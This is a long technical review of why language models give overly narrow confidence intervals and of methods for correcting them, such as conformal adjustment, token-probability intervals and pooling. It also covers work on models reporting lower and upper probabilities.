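Lower confidence levels are a better test of the tunnel theory, because coverage should fall in proportion to the stated level. In Bahaj and colleagues' test, the same model's 95% intervals contained 60.3% of the answers to medical questions, which implies a β of about 0.63. Its 60% intervals should then have contained about 38% of the answers, but they contained 60.4%. The theory could still be right if the model knew many of the answers, since a number it is sure of has no tails to ignore. The tunnel would then explain the results only on the remaining questions.

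The theory fits newer models better. Qin and Andriushchenko found that the shortfall in coverage grew as the requested level rose. With a β of 0.85, the theory predicts a shortfall of 12 points at the 80% level and 14 at the 95% level. If every interval were instead 70% of the correct width and the errors followed a normal distribution, the shortfall would shrink from 17 points at the 80% level to 12 at the 95% level. However, the shortfall would also grow if a model adjusted its intervals too little for the requested level.

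Epstein and colleagues suggest that a tunnel could arise when a model works through a problem step by step, settles on one set of assumptions, and gives a range that fits them. For example, it might estimate the weight of the world's ants from a guess at their number without accounting for how far off the guess could be. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found comparable overconfidence in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which it included as controls without extended reasoning. The tunnel also doesn't explain intervals in the wrong place, such as those for health conditions whose prevalence the models badly underestimated.

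### Small samples

The naive sampling account also involves mistaking part of a distribution for the whole, in this case a few remembered examples for the entire population. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of someone asked for the population of Burma. The person recalls that Burma is in Asia, thinks of a few other Asian countries, and uses the spread of their populations as the interval.

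A 50% interval constructed this way from four remembered countries would contain only 39% of the population of values even if it were perfectly centred, because small samples tend to understate the spread. The sample will usually be off-centre as well, which reduces the figure to 34%. Hansson and colleagues also simulated the process on 188 countries. When they used the smallest and largest of three recalled values as a 100% interval, only about half of the intervals contained the true value.

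Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed the account in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), and later experiments supported it. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that people sometimes guessed values that they identified as the least likely when asked directly. The results fit better with the idea that people draw a small sample, limited by short-term memory, when the question arrives than with the idea that they have already stored a summary of the distribution.

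A language model has no obvious equivalent of this memory limit. The closest parallel is the few comparisons it might write out before answering. If naive sampling applies to models, a prompt that requires twenty comparisons should produce wider intervals than one that requires three.

Asking models how likely a given interval is to contain the true value would help to distinguish naive sampling from the tunnel. Naive sampling distorts how models set bounds but hardly affects these judgments, so if it is the cause, the average answer for a correct 90% interval should be about 90%. Under the tunnel explanation, a model with a β of 0.65 would answer about 99% on average, because most slices would fall entirely inside the interval.

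### Being informative

People may also give narrow intervals because wide ones seem unhelpful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which they examined in three studies where people ranked estimates by preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997) apply the trade-off to confidence intervals and argue that researchers should consider how the person giving an estimate communicates with the person using it.

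On this account, people who are asked for a 90% interval give the sort of range that would be useful in conversation, so the requested confidence level has little effect on the range, as Jørgensen found with software developers. The account also predicts especially poor coverage when people know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave answers they weren't confident in, because any answer they could be confident in would have been too vague. When "don't know" was an option, they could avoid giving either kind of answer.

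The evidence on whether declining to answer helps models is not encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the questions in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, and most invalid responses in the study were refusals or requests for clarification. Few of the intervals it did give contained the true value. But the prompt asked for three numbers, so the model might have skipped many more questions if it had been offered a "don't know" option.

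### Imitating human ranges

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, so a model that gave ranges as narrow as people usually do would be overprecise too. This is consistent with models giving narrower ranges when the prompt names no confidence level, but it doesn't explain why newer models generally have better coverage.

Scientific writing may be a worse guide to how wide an interval should be than ordinary conversation. A published 95% confidence interval for a survey result usually covers only sampling error. If 40% of 1,000 respondents smoke, the interval is about 37% to 43%. That range is sensible for someone who has the survey, but much too narrow for someone guessing its result. The sample prompt in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* asks for "a 95% confidence interval" for a population percentage, so the models may have given the kind of interval published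 with a survey result. Researchers could test this by asking instead for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the figure.

### Training after the first stage

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions, then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training and worse calibrated afterwards, even when they become more accurate. It attributes this partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. People who rate answers might also prefer a precise-looking range to a vague one.

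The evidence on how post-training affects calibration is mixed, and it covers single confidence scores rather than intervals. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 was well calibrated before RLHF and that the chat version was more sensitive to paraphrasing. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra RLHF had a slightly lower calibration error than the original (0.325 versus 0.365), but its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that training on examples of reasoning often made calibration worse on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning then partly reversed this.

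A model may also be too confident in whatever it has just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four mutually exclusive options. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. If the same effect holds for intervals, a model should give its own interval a lower probability when a user presents it as someone else's.

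To measure how much this training contributes to overprecision, researchers would have to compare the same model's intervals before and after the training. They could calculate both sets of intervals from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, since a model without instruction training may not respond properly when asked for bounds.

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment widens a model's intervals by an amount learned from questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues' version works as follows for 90% intervals and 99 calibration questions:

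1. Ask the model for an interval on each question.
2. Score each interval by how far the truth lies outside it. If the truth is inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer bound.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest.
4. Subtract that number from the lower bound of every new interval and add it to the upper bound.

On FermiEval, the bounds are exponents of ten. An interval of 5 to 7 scores 2 if the true answer is 9, and −1 if it is 6. If the 90th smallest score is 2, a new interval of 4 to 6 becomes 2 to 8, so "ten thousand to one million" becomes "one hundred to one hundred million". If the 90th smallest score were negative, the model's intervals would be too wide and the adjustment would shrink them.

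The method works because nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 old ones. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. If it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the widened interval contains the truth. This 90% chance holds however bad the original intervals are. In general, the rank to use is the nominal level times one more than the number of calibration questions, rounded up.

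With 500 calibration questions, Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three of their main models. These are the average interval scores (lower is better):

| Nominal level | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The paper's abstract gives a single reduction of 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level.

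Even the improved scores are poor. When a tenth of 90% intervals miss the true value, the average interval score is the average width plus twice the average distance by which those intervals miss. A score of 21.9 therefore means that either the average interval spans more than ten powers of ten or the misses are off by more than five powers of ten on average. An interval from a thousand to ten trillion may accurately reflect the model's record, but it would rarely help anyone make a decision.

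### What a constant widening can't repair

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to each kind of question. Suppose a model gives intervals of the same width for 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. All the easy intervals contain the truth but only 15 of the hard ones do, so coverage is 65%. Widening every interval by the same amount could bring the number of hard intervals that contain the truth to 40, and overall coverage to 90%. But the easy intervals would be wider than necessary, and the hard ones would still have only 80% coverage. Because the widths would all still be equal, a user couldn't use them to tell easy questions from hard ones.

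*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* instead scales the correction to each interval's width. It divides the error of each estimate by the width of its interval and selects the ratio at the appropriate rank. The corrected interval for a new estimate then extends that many original widths on either side of the estimate. The selected ratios were typically between 2 and 5. The paper calls this a two- to fivefold expansion, but the intervals became four to ten times as wide because the extension applies on both sides. For example, an estimate of 40% with an interval of 36% to 44% gets a new interval of 24% to 56% with a ratio of 2, or 0% to 80% with a ratio of 5.

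Scaling preserves the relative widths of the model's intervals across questions, which helps if wider intervals go with larger errors. If they don't, scaling magnifies meaningless differences. It also fails when a model gives the same number for both bounds, as the FermiEval prompt allows, because an interval with zero width can't be widened by multiplication.

Small calibration sets are another problem. The paper recommends at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but 95% intervals need at least 19. With only 15, the rule would call for the 16th smallest score, which doesn't exist. The paper used 30 of each subject's 100 questions for calibration, and with 30 the rule selects the largest score. One bad estimate could therefore determine the width of every corrected interval for that model and subject.

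*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a similar problem when it applied conformal methods to the grades models give to other texts. Coverage was close to 90% for most methods on summaries but usually fell short of that on reasoning tasks, possibly because those tasks had far fewer examples to learn from.

The new questions also have to resemble the calibration questions. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value much more often for news forecasts than for population statistics, so a correction learned from news forecasts would leave its population intervals too narrow. Someone who asks a model about an unusual subject, with no similar questions whose answers are known, can't rely on the guarantee.

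### Intervals from token probabilities

A researcher can also ignore the model's stated bounds and calculate an interval from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, then selected numbers from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeded the nominal level.

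Suppose the model gives 10⁶ a probability of 0.5, 10⁷ a probability of 0.3 and 10¹² a probability of 0.15. The 90% set contains all three. Epstein and colleagues score the set as the interval from its smallest to its largest number, 10⁶ to 10¹², which includes several values to which the model gave low probability.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated bounds | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated bounds | Score, token probabilities |
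|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage was far better, but the interval score at the 90% level got worse, perhaps because of gaps like the one in the example. Conformal adjustment had better scores at all three levels.

Epstein and colleagues recommend token probabilities when there are no calibration questions. They also describe adjusting the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling, but this step needs calibration questions with known answers to choose T. With T = 2, the probabilities of three candidate numbers change from 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 to about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, so a 90% set needs all three numbers instead of two.

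The improvement in coverage shows that GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were spread over more answers than its stated intervals covered, so at least some of the narrowness arose when it wrote the bounds. The tunnel hypothesis predicts this, and the idea that models prefer informative ranges is also consistent with it. But the request for bounds allowed some brief reasoning, while the request for a single number did not, so the reasoning may have narrowed the intervals.

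Token probabilities are harder to use when an answer has several digits. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) solves this for numbers with a fixed number of digits. To find the probability that a three-digit number lies between 237 and 684, a program can work digit by digit instead of checking all 448 possibilities. Any number starting with 3, 4 or 5 counts, so the probability of that first digit is enough. The program needs the second digit only for numbers starting with 2 or 6, and the third only for those starting with 23 or 68. The same method gives exact percentiles, so intervals at different confidence levels always nest.

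The spread of a model's outputs doesn't necessarily show how far they are from the truth. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimated the distribution of the numbers a model would generate, without sampling them repeatedly. For two Llama models, its 90% intervals had coverage of 90% to 92%, but this measures how well the method recovered the models' output distributions, not how often the intervals contained the true value. If a model always gave the same wrong number, its output distribution would be narrow and intervals based on it would miss the true value.

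### Pooling repeated answers

If the tunnel theory is right, a researcher can recover the correct interval by asking the same question many times. Epstein and colleagues prove that taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds then gives a 90% interval. Averaging the bounds wouldn't help much, because the averaged interval would be about as narrow as a typical single one.

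With a β of 0.65, the slice can start anywhere from 0 to 0.35 on the full distribution. The lower bound of a 90% interval then falls somewhere between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile, with every position equally likely. The point one-twentieth of the way along that range is the 5th percentile (3.25 + 1.75). This holds for any β, so the researcher doesn't need to know its value.

Epstein and colleagues did not test the theorem on a model. They describe a related method that samples many answers at different temperatures and uses their percentiles as bounds, but dropped it because of the cost.

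Bahaj and colleagues' results suggest that pooling would not widen the intervals enough. On finance questions, GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals had 21% coverage, which implies a β of about 0.22. If the slices started at random points, the range from the lowest to the highest bound across three runs should have had about 60% coverage, but it had 36%. The model's repeated answers seem to have stayed closer together than the theory assumes, and pooling can't recover values that no run includes. The model's full distribution may also have been wrong, in which case even perfect pooling would not correct the intervals.

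### Training for better intervals

Training could in principle teach models to produce wide enough intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using the interval score, calculated on logarithms, as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they haven't tried it. The reward would need to cover a range of confidence levels, because a model trained only on 90% intervals could learn one width and keep using it when a prompt asked for 50%.

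*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes an interval score in its reward, along with separate terms for coverage and excess width. However, its model works on tables of data and isn't a language model.

Training models on scores for single probabilities has had mixed results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, but it would lose the reward for correctness. If a correct answer earns one point and the Brier penalty has equal weight, an answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, earns *p*² on average, so the most probable answer is the best choice.

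In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained on such a reward had better Brier scores and lower calibration error than the original model on 965 new questions. But Singh, Reddy and Chopra say in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) that this kind of training makes calibration worse in practice, and they propose a remedy.

The closest work on quantities rewards whole distributions. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question 12 times during training and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score the answers as a set. They rewarded each answer by how much it improved the set's score.

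In their example, the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error would favour 4 and penalize 8 most, which would push all the answers together. Their method gives 4 and 8 a reward of about 0.36 each and 3 only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the truth and 3 adds little when 4 is already included.

The trained model, Qwen3-4B, had better-calibrated uncertainty than models trained on single answers, and it predicted program speed and chemical properties more accurately. But this uncertainty came from the spread of its repeated answers. The training didn't teach the model to write better lower and upper bounds in one reply.

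*GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closer to that. Its model predicts how fast GPU code will run by assigning a probability to each of seven speed ranges, and one version of the reward includes the CRPS of these probabilities. A program could turn such a forecast into an interval at any level. Yan and colleagues also train with the CRPS, but they apply it to digit probabilities, and their method can use incomplete data such as "longer than ten seconds". They report more accurate distributions of code running times. None of these projects rewards a language model for the interval score of the bounds it writes, so it is unclear how much that would help.

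### Whose uncertainty is it?

A corrected interval combines the model's answer with its record on other questions (the calibration data). In the FermiEval-style example, the model gave a range of two powers of ten and the adjustment added four more, so most of the final width came from the calibration data. If the model had given a single number every time, all of the width would have come from the calibration data, and the interval would still have had 90% coverage on similar questions.

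This makes little difference to someone who only wants reliable bounds. A person who knows that a friend always underestimates journey times can add twenty minutes to the friend's estimate and arrive on time, whatever the friend believes. But the person can't tell from the extra twenty minutes whether the friend was less sure of this journey than of the last one.

Researchers could test whether the model's stated widths are useful by building a second set of intervals around its central estimates, all with the same width on a log scale. Conformal adjustment would give both sets the right coverage. If the model's adjusted intervals then had no better interval score than the second set, its stated widths would have added nothing useful.

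An interval built from token probabilities comes entirely from the model if nobody tunes those probabilities on known answers. The model's contribution is harder to separate from that of the calibration data when the model has been trained on thousands of scored forecasts to give wider ranges, because the data then shape its behaviour directly. Its wider interval on a new question might reflect a better estimate of its uncertainty on that question, or just a general tendency to give wider ranges. Either could produce good average coverage, so a test would have to check whether the intervals are still wider on questions where the model's errors are larger.

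## What happens when a model is asked for a range of probabilities?

Models will give a lower and an upper probability when a prompt asks for them, and the width of the range is somewhat informative. In a test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5's widths separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its single confidence scores did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's widths did somewhat better than its single scores. An experiment with scrambled words suggests that the width can also reflect something that a single number doesn't. But these tests didn't measure whether the ranges were correct.

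### Lower and upper probabilities as prices

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who considers $0.60 a fair price for a ticket on a team winning a tournament gives that team a 60% chance.

People who know little about the team may not have a single fair price. Someone might pay up to $0.40 for the ticket but refuse to sell it for less than $0.80, and do neither at prices in between. In Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the highest price a person would pay is the *lower probability*, and the lowest price they would accept is the *upper probability*. *Imprecise Probability I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the gap between the two to the spread between buying and selling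 prices in a market.

These prices have to fit together. Suppose four teams remain, so that exactly one of four tickets will pay $1:

- The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1. If they added up to 1.10, the person would pay $1.10 for a set of tickets worth exactly $1.
- The upper probabilities must add up to at least 1. If they added up to 0.90, the person would sell the set for $0.90 and then owe $1.

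The first condition applies only if at most one answer can be right, because a set with two winning tickets would be worth more than $1.10. The second applies only if the list includes every possible answer, because otherwise the seller might owe nothing.

In the lecture slides *Imprecise probability foundations*, Quaeghebeur (2026) adds that each bound must be reachable, which means that at least one set of probabilities adding up to 1 includes that bound and fits inside all the ranges.

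| Team | Reported range | Reachable range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Sums of lower and upper bounds | 0.60 and 1.50 | 0.60 and 1.40 |

The reported ranges meet both sum conditions, but team A can't have a probability of 0.90, because the other three teams have at least 0.20 between them.

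Walley tentatively suggested that the width of a range could measure how much evidence a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a counterexample in which one witness reports that a coin favours heads and another, equally reliable, reports that it favours tails. Someone who hears both has more evidence than before but may still need a wide range. A wide range can therefore reflect conflicting evidence as well as a lack of evidence.

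### Four ways to ask

Yang and colleagues' main prompt asks for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability of each answer, and requires the lower probabilities to add up to no more than 1. A program checks this and repeats the request until the reply complies, so the results can't show how often models break the rule. The program doesn't check the upper probabilities.

In the betting prompt, the model gives each answer a price, which is the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1. The prompt includes instructions to maximize expected profit and to consider unclear names, ambiguous events and the chance that several answers are equally correct. A program then calculates the entropy of the prices, which is zero when one answer is priced at $1 and highest when all the answers have the same price.

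The instruction to maximize profit does not affect the best prices. If exactly one answer is right, a model that buys every ticket pays $1 and receives $1, whatever the individual prices are. If several answers are right, the prices should add up to more than $1. In the question about the host of the 2019 Cricket World Cup, the options include England, Wales and the United Kingdom. Someone who would accept all three should pay nearly $3 for the set, but the prompt forbids this. The prompt is best read as a request for ordinary probabilities with a reminder about ambiguity.

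The range prompt has the same difficulty. A model that was sure England and Wales both counted as correct would need to give each a lower probability near 1, but the sum rule limits the average of the two to 0.5.

With a third prompt, the model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is correct. These *possibility scores* don't have to add up to any particular total. The measure of uncertainty is the second-highest score divided by the highest. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.33, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.

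The last method builds a range from single probabilities. The researchers ask several models, or the same model five times, and take the lowest and highest replies as the bounds. Replies of 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70 become a range of 0.55 to 0.70. When all the replies come from one model, the width of this *pooled range* measures only how much that model's replies vary between samples. Unlike the other prompts, this one asks how likely people or models are to *give* the answer to the question, and only adds that correct answers should generally get higher probabilities.

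### An experiment with scrambled words

Researchers can rarely tell why a model is uncertain about a real question, so Yang and colleagues invented a task where they could control two causes of uncertainty separately. GPT-5-mini saw examples of inputs and outputs and had to apply the same rule to a new input. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front, so WORD became JBEQ and then QJBE. A program then changed each letter to lowercase with a fixed probability, which might turn QJBE into QjBE. These changes were unpredictable, and the grading ignored them.

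The researchers first gave the model 80 examples and raised the probability of lowercase letters from 0 to 0.5. They ran each setting 25 times, five times on each of five sets of examples. The uncertainty from the single-number and betting prompts rose roughly in proportion to the noise. The stated and pooled ranges stayed about the same width, and the possibility scores changed a little.

Yang and colleagues then fixed the probability of lowercase letters at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its stated ranges narrowed. It continued to show high uncertainty with the single-number prompt, which they count as a failure.

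The single number may not be a mistake, because the model may have been answering a stricter question in which capitals matter. For a four-letter word, the most likely exact output is all capitals, with a probability of only 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A model that knew the rule perfectly would be right to report 32% if it thought capitals mattered, even though the grader would mark all its answers correct.

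The experiment is still good evidence that the ranges contain information beyond the model's single-number confidence. A model that has learned the rule should give a narrow range around 32%, and the ranges did narrow as the model learned. If their width had followed the single-number confidence, it should have grown with the noise. However, the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle. The widths also matched the errors better in direction than in size. The widths of the pooled ranges varied only between about 0.5 and 0.65, while the error rate varied between about 0.1 and 0.5.

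In a related test, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano each gave probabilities for the same list of possible outputs. The gap between the lowest and highest probability for an output separated correct outputs from incorrect ones much better than the average probability did. This is hard to interpret, because a range of 0 to 0.05 is as narrow as a range of 0.95 to 1, even though the first means the output is almost certainly wrong.

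### Right and wrong answers to real questions

Yang and colleagues next tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, on 200 questions from each of three sets. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MAQA and AmbigQA have open-ended questions, some of them ambiguous. For the open-ended questions, the models first listed the possible answers. The main comparison used only unambiguous questions.

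The researchers scored each method by how well its uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones, a measure called AUROC on which 50% is chance. These are the averages over five repeats, with standard deviations:

| Model and questions | Single probability | Top four answers | Stated range | Pooled range | Possibility scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 85.9 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 1.4 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 88.0 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 2.2 |
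| GPT-5, MAQA | 75.8 ± 1.9 | 76.7 ± 0.9 | 77.1 ± 0.6 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 72.3 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 77.6 ± 1.4 | 76.7 ± 1.4 | 77.1 ± 0.4 | 79.3 ± 1.3 | 74.3 ± 2.3 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 73.3 ± 2.2 | 76.5 ± 2.3 | 78.6 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 2.0 | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Gemini, MAQA | 68.9 ± 2.6 | 70.3 ± 2.9 | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 68.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemini, AmbigQA | 66.9 ± 2.1 | 67.0 ± 0.9 | 71.3 ± 1.9 | 59.8 ± 4.7 | 67.8 ± 0.9 |

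The "top four" prompt asks for four answers with a probability for each, but the score uses only the first probability.

For GPT-5, the stated range and the single probability did about equally well. The differences were 0.3, 1.3 and −0.4 points, all smaller than the standard deviations of the single-probability results. For Gemini, the stated range did 4 to 5 points better than the single probability on all three sets. Some of that gain doesn't require ranges, since the top-four prompt came within 3 points of the stated range on two of them.

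Pooled ranges gave the best results for GPT-5 but did seven points worse than a single probability for Gemini on AmbigQA. They also take more compute because they need five replies per question, while stated ranges take about as much as single probabilities.

The standard deviations probably make the results look more precise than they are. An AUROC of about 77% would typically vary by at least three points across new samples of 200 questions. For GPT-5 on AmbigQA, the stated range's result had a standard deviation of only 0.4, so the five repeats seem to have used the same questions. Gemini's gains are probably real, because they appear on all three sets, but they could be noticeably larger or smaller on other questions.

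Even a real gain doesn't show that a range's width adds information beyond its position, because ranges centred near 1 have to be narrow. GPT-5's results are about what a model would produce if it always gave the widest possible range centred on a best guess above 0.5. Only a comparison of answers whose ranges have similar midpoints could rule out the possibility that width just reflects position.

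A ranking measure such as AUROC is a reasonable choice because no continuous score can ensure that an honest range scores better than every other report. But AUROC can't show whether the ranges are correct. Checking that would require counting how often answers with similar ranges are right.

### Ambiguous questions

The betting prompt was the best method for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. On MAQA, it did better than asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

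Yang and colleagues also compared the betting prompt with a reference distribution that other researchers had built by counting how often each answer appears alongside the question in a large collection of text. A question is presumably more ambiguous when its answers are more evenly spread in that collection. Given two questions, the betting prompt gave the higher uncertainty to the more ambiguous one 73% of the time, compared with 66% and 52% for two methods that sample answers repeatedly.

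The bets may have contributed little to this success, because the prompt also includes descriptions of several kinds of ambiguity and an instruction to consider them. The paper's appendices don't reproduce the plain single-number prompt, but that prompt follows earlier work in which such prompts usually contain only a request for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. A fair comparison would add the same sentences about ambiguity to the plain prompt. This objection doesn't apply to the stated ranges, because the prompt used for them doesn't mention ambiguity either.

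When the researchers included ambiguous questions in the test of right and wrong answers, they multiplied the uncertainty from the betting prompt by the uncertainty from the ranges. The product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did. But they counted only one reference answer per question as right, so "Wales" was marked wrong if the reference was "England". A measure that detects ambiguity would predict such mismatches well, even though the answers are valid.

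### A score that ignores the upper bounds

For a single answer, Yang and colleagues measure second-order uncertainty by the width of its range, which is what the AUROC table uses. For a question as a whole, the exact measure is the largest width for any group of answers, such as "team B or team C wins". The number of groups doubles with each extra answer, so they use a simpler formula that can't be lower than the exact measure when the ranges are coherent:

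- question-level uncertainty = 1 − the sum of the lower probabilities

In the tournament example, this gives 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which happens to match the width of team A's reachable range. With only two possible answers and coherent ranges, the formula always equals the width. With more answers it can be badly wrong, because it doesn't use the upper probabilities.

Suppose the lower probabilities for the four teams stay the same but the upper ones are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. These add up to exactly 1, so only the upper probabilities fit the ranges, yet the formula still gives a score of 0.40. Raising each lower probability to the lowest value that fits the other ranges would correct the score to zero, but Yang and colleagues' program checks only that the lower probabilities don't add up to more than 1.

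The formula is also misleading when the list of answers is incomplete. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly 0.3 for one listed answer, exactly 0.2 for the other, and 0.5 that neither is right. The formula would give a question-level uncertainty of 0.5, even though all three probabilities are exact. A "none of the above" option would fix this. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) always includes one, although it asks for single probabilities that add up to 1 instead of ranges. Yang and colleagues include an equivalent option only with the possibility scores.

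These problems affect one of the paper's more interesting results. Yang and colleagues measured how far each model's probabilities were from the reference distribution, and used this distance to represent second-order uncertainty. The question-level score from the stated ranges followed the distance more closely than single-number confidence did. This suggests that the lower probabilities add up to less when the model's probabilities are less accurate, but it is not evidence about the upper ones. The distance is also a measure of error, and a model can be far from the reference without being uncertain.

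### The answer with the highest lower probability

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the ranges could explain which answer a model chooses. On AmbigQA, they compared each choice with the answer that had the highest single, lower or upper probability. They also tried averaging the probabilities over several clarified versions of the question. The model's choice matched the answer with the highest lower probability most often.

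In the tournament example, team A has both the highest lower probability and the highest upper probability, so both rules choose A. The rules disagree only in cases such as 0.40 to 0.50 for A and 0.20 to 0.70 for B. A is then the cautious choice because its worst case is better. Decision theorists call the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case *maximin*. The result might mean that models choose cautiously.

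Two less interesting explanations are possible. The sum rule prevents two answers from both having a lower probability of 0.6, but they can both have an upper probability of 0.9. Ties and near ties are therefore more likely among the upper probabilities, so the highest one is a poorer guide to the model's choice. The model also chose its answer before assessing the candidates, so it might have given that answer a high lower probability for consistency. Asking for the ranges in a separate session, without showing the model its choice, would test the second explanation.

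### Beta distributions over confidence

Unlike a range, a distribution shows which probabilities are more plausible than others. In an earlier paper, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked a model for its best guess and the two parameters of a beta distribution describing how likely that guess was to be correct. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30) both have a mean of 0.4, but Beta(2, 3) puts 90% of its weight between about 0.10 and 0.75, and Beta(20, 30) between about 0.3 and 0.5. Beta(20, 30) therefore expresses much less uncertainty about the probability.

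They compared this with a fixed list of 12 phrases, such as "Likely" and "Almost certainly". GPT-4o had assigned a distribution to each phrase in advance, so the model only had to pick a phrase. The table shows the calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, on science exam questions (SciQ) and on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

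| Model | SciQ, own beta | SciQ, fixed phrase | TruthfulQA, own beta | TruthfulQA, fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The fixed phrases did better in all six comparisons. These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may handle the parameters better.

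The results don't show whether the spread of a model's beta distribution was informative, because the measures combine the spread with the mean. Wang and colleagues also report Brier scores, which they calculate from probabilities drawn at random from the distribution. On average, this gives the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so if two distributions have the same mean, the wider one gets a worse (higher) score. For example, if the answer is right, Beta(2, 3) scores about 0.40 and Beta(20, 30) about 0.36. Even a model that knew very little would get a better score by reporting a narrow distribution.

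Some prompts give the model fixed ranges to choose from instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model chooses one of ten classes, such as "Likely", which stands for 0.6 to 0.7. Every class is 0.1 wide, so the choice shows the model's approximate confidence but not its second-order uncertainty.

Comparing ranges with distributions is also difficult in other kinds of neural network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that many researchers consider the two impossible to compare because their meanings and assumptions differ.

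### Ranges calculated from several versions of a model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build on the same theory but calculate the ranges instead of asking the model for them. They start with an open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and train several small add-ons for it, each with different settings and a different sample of the training data, which gives them several slightly different versions of the model. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any version assigns to it.

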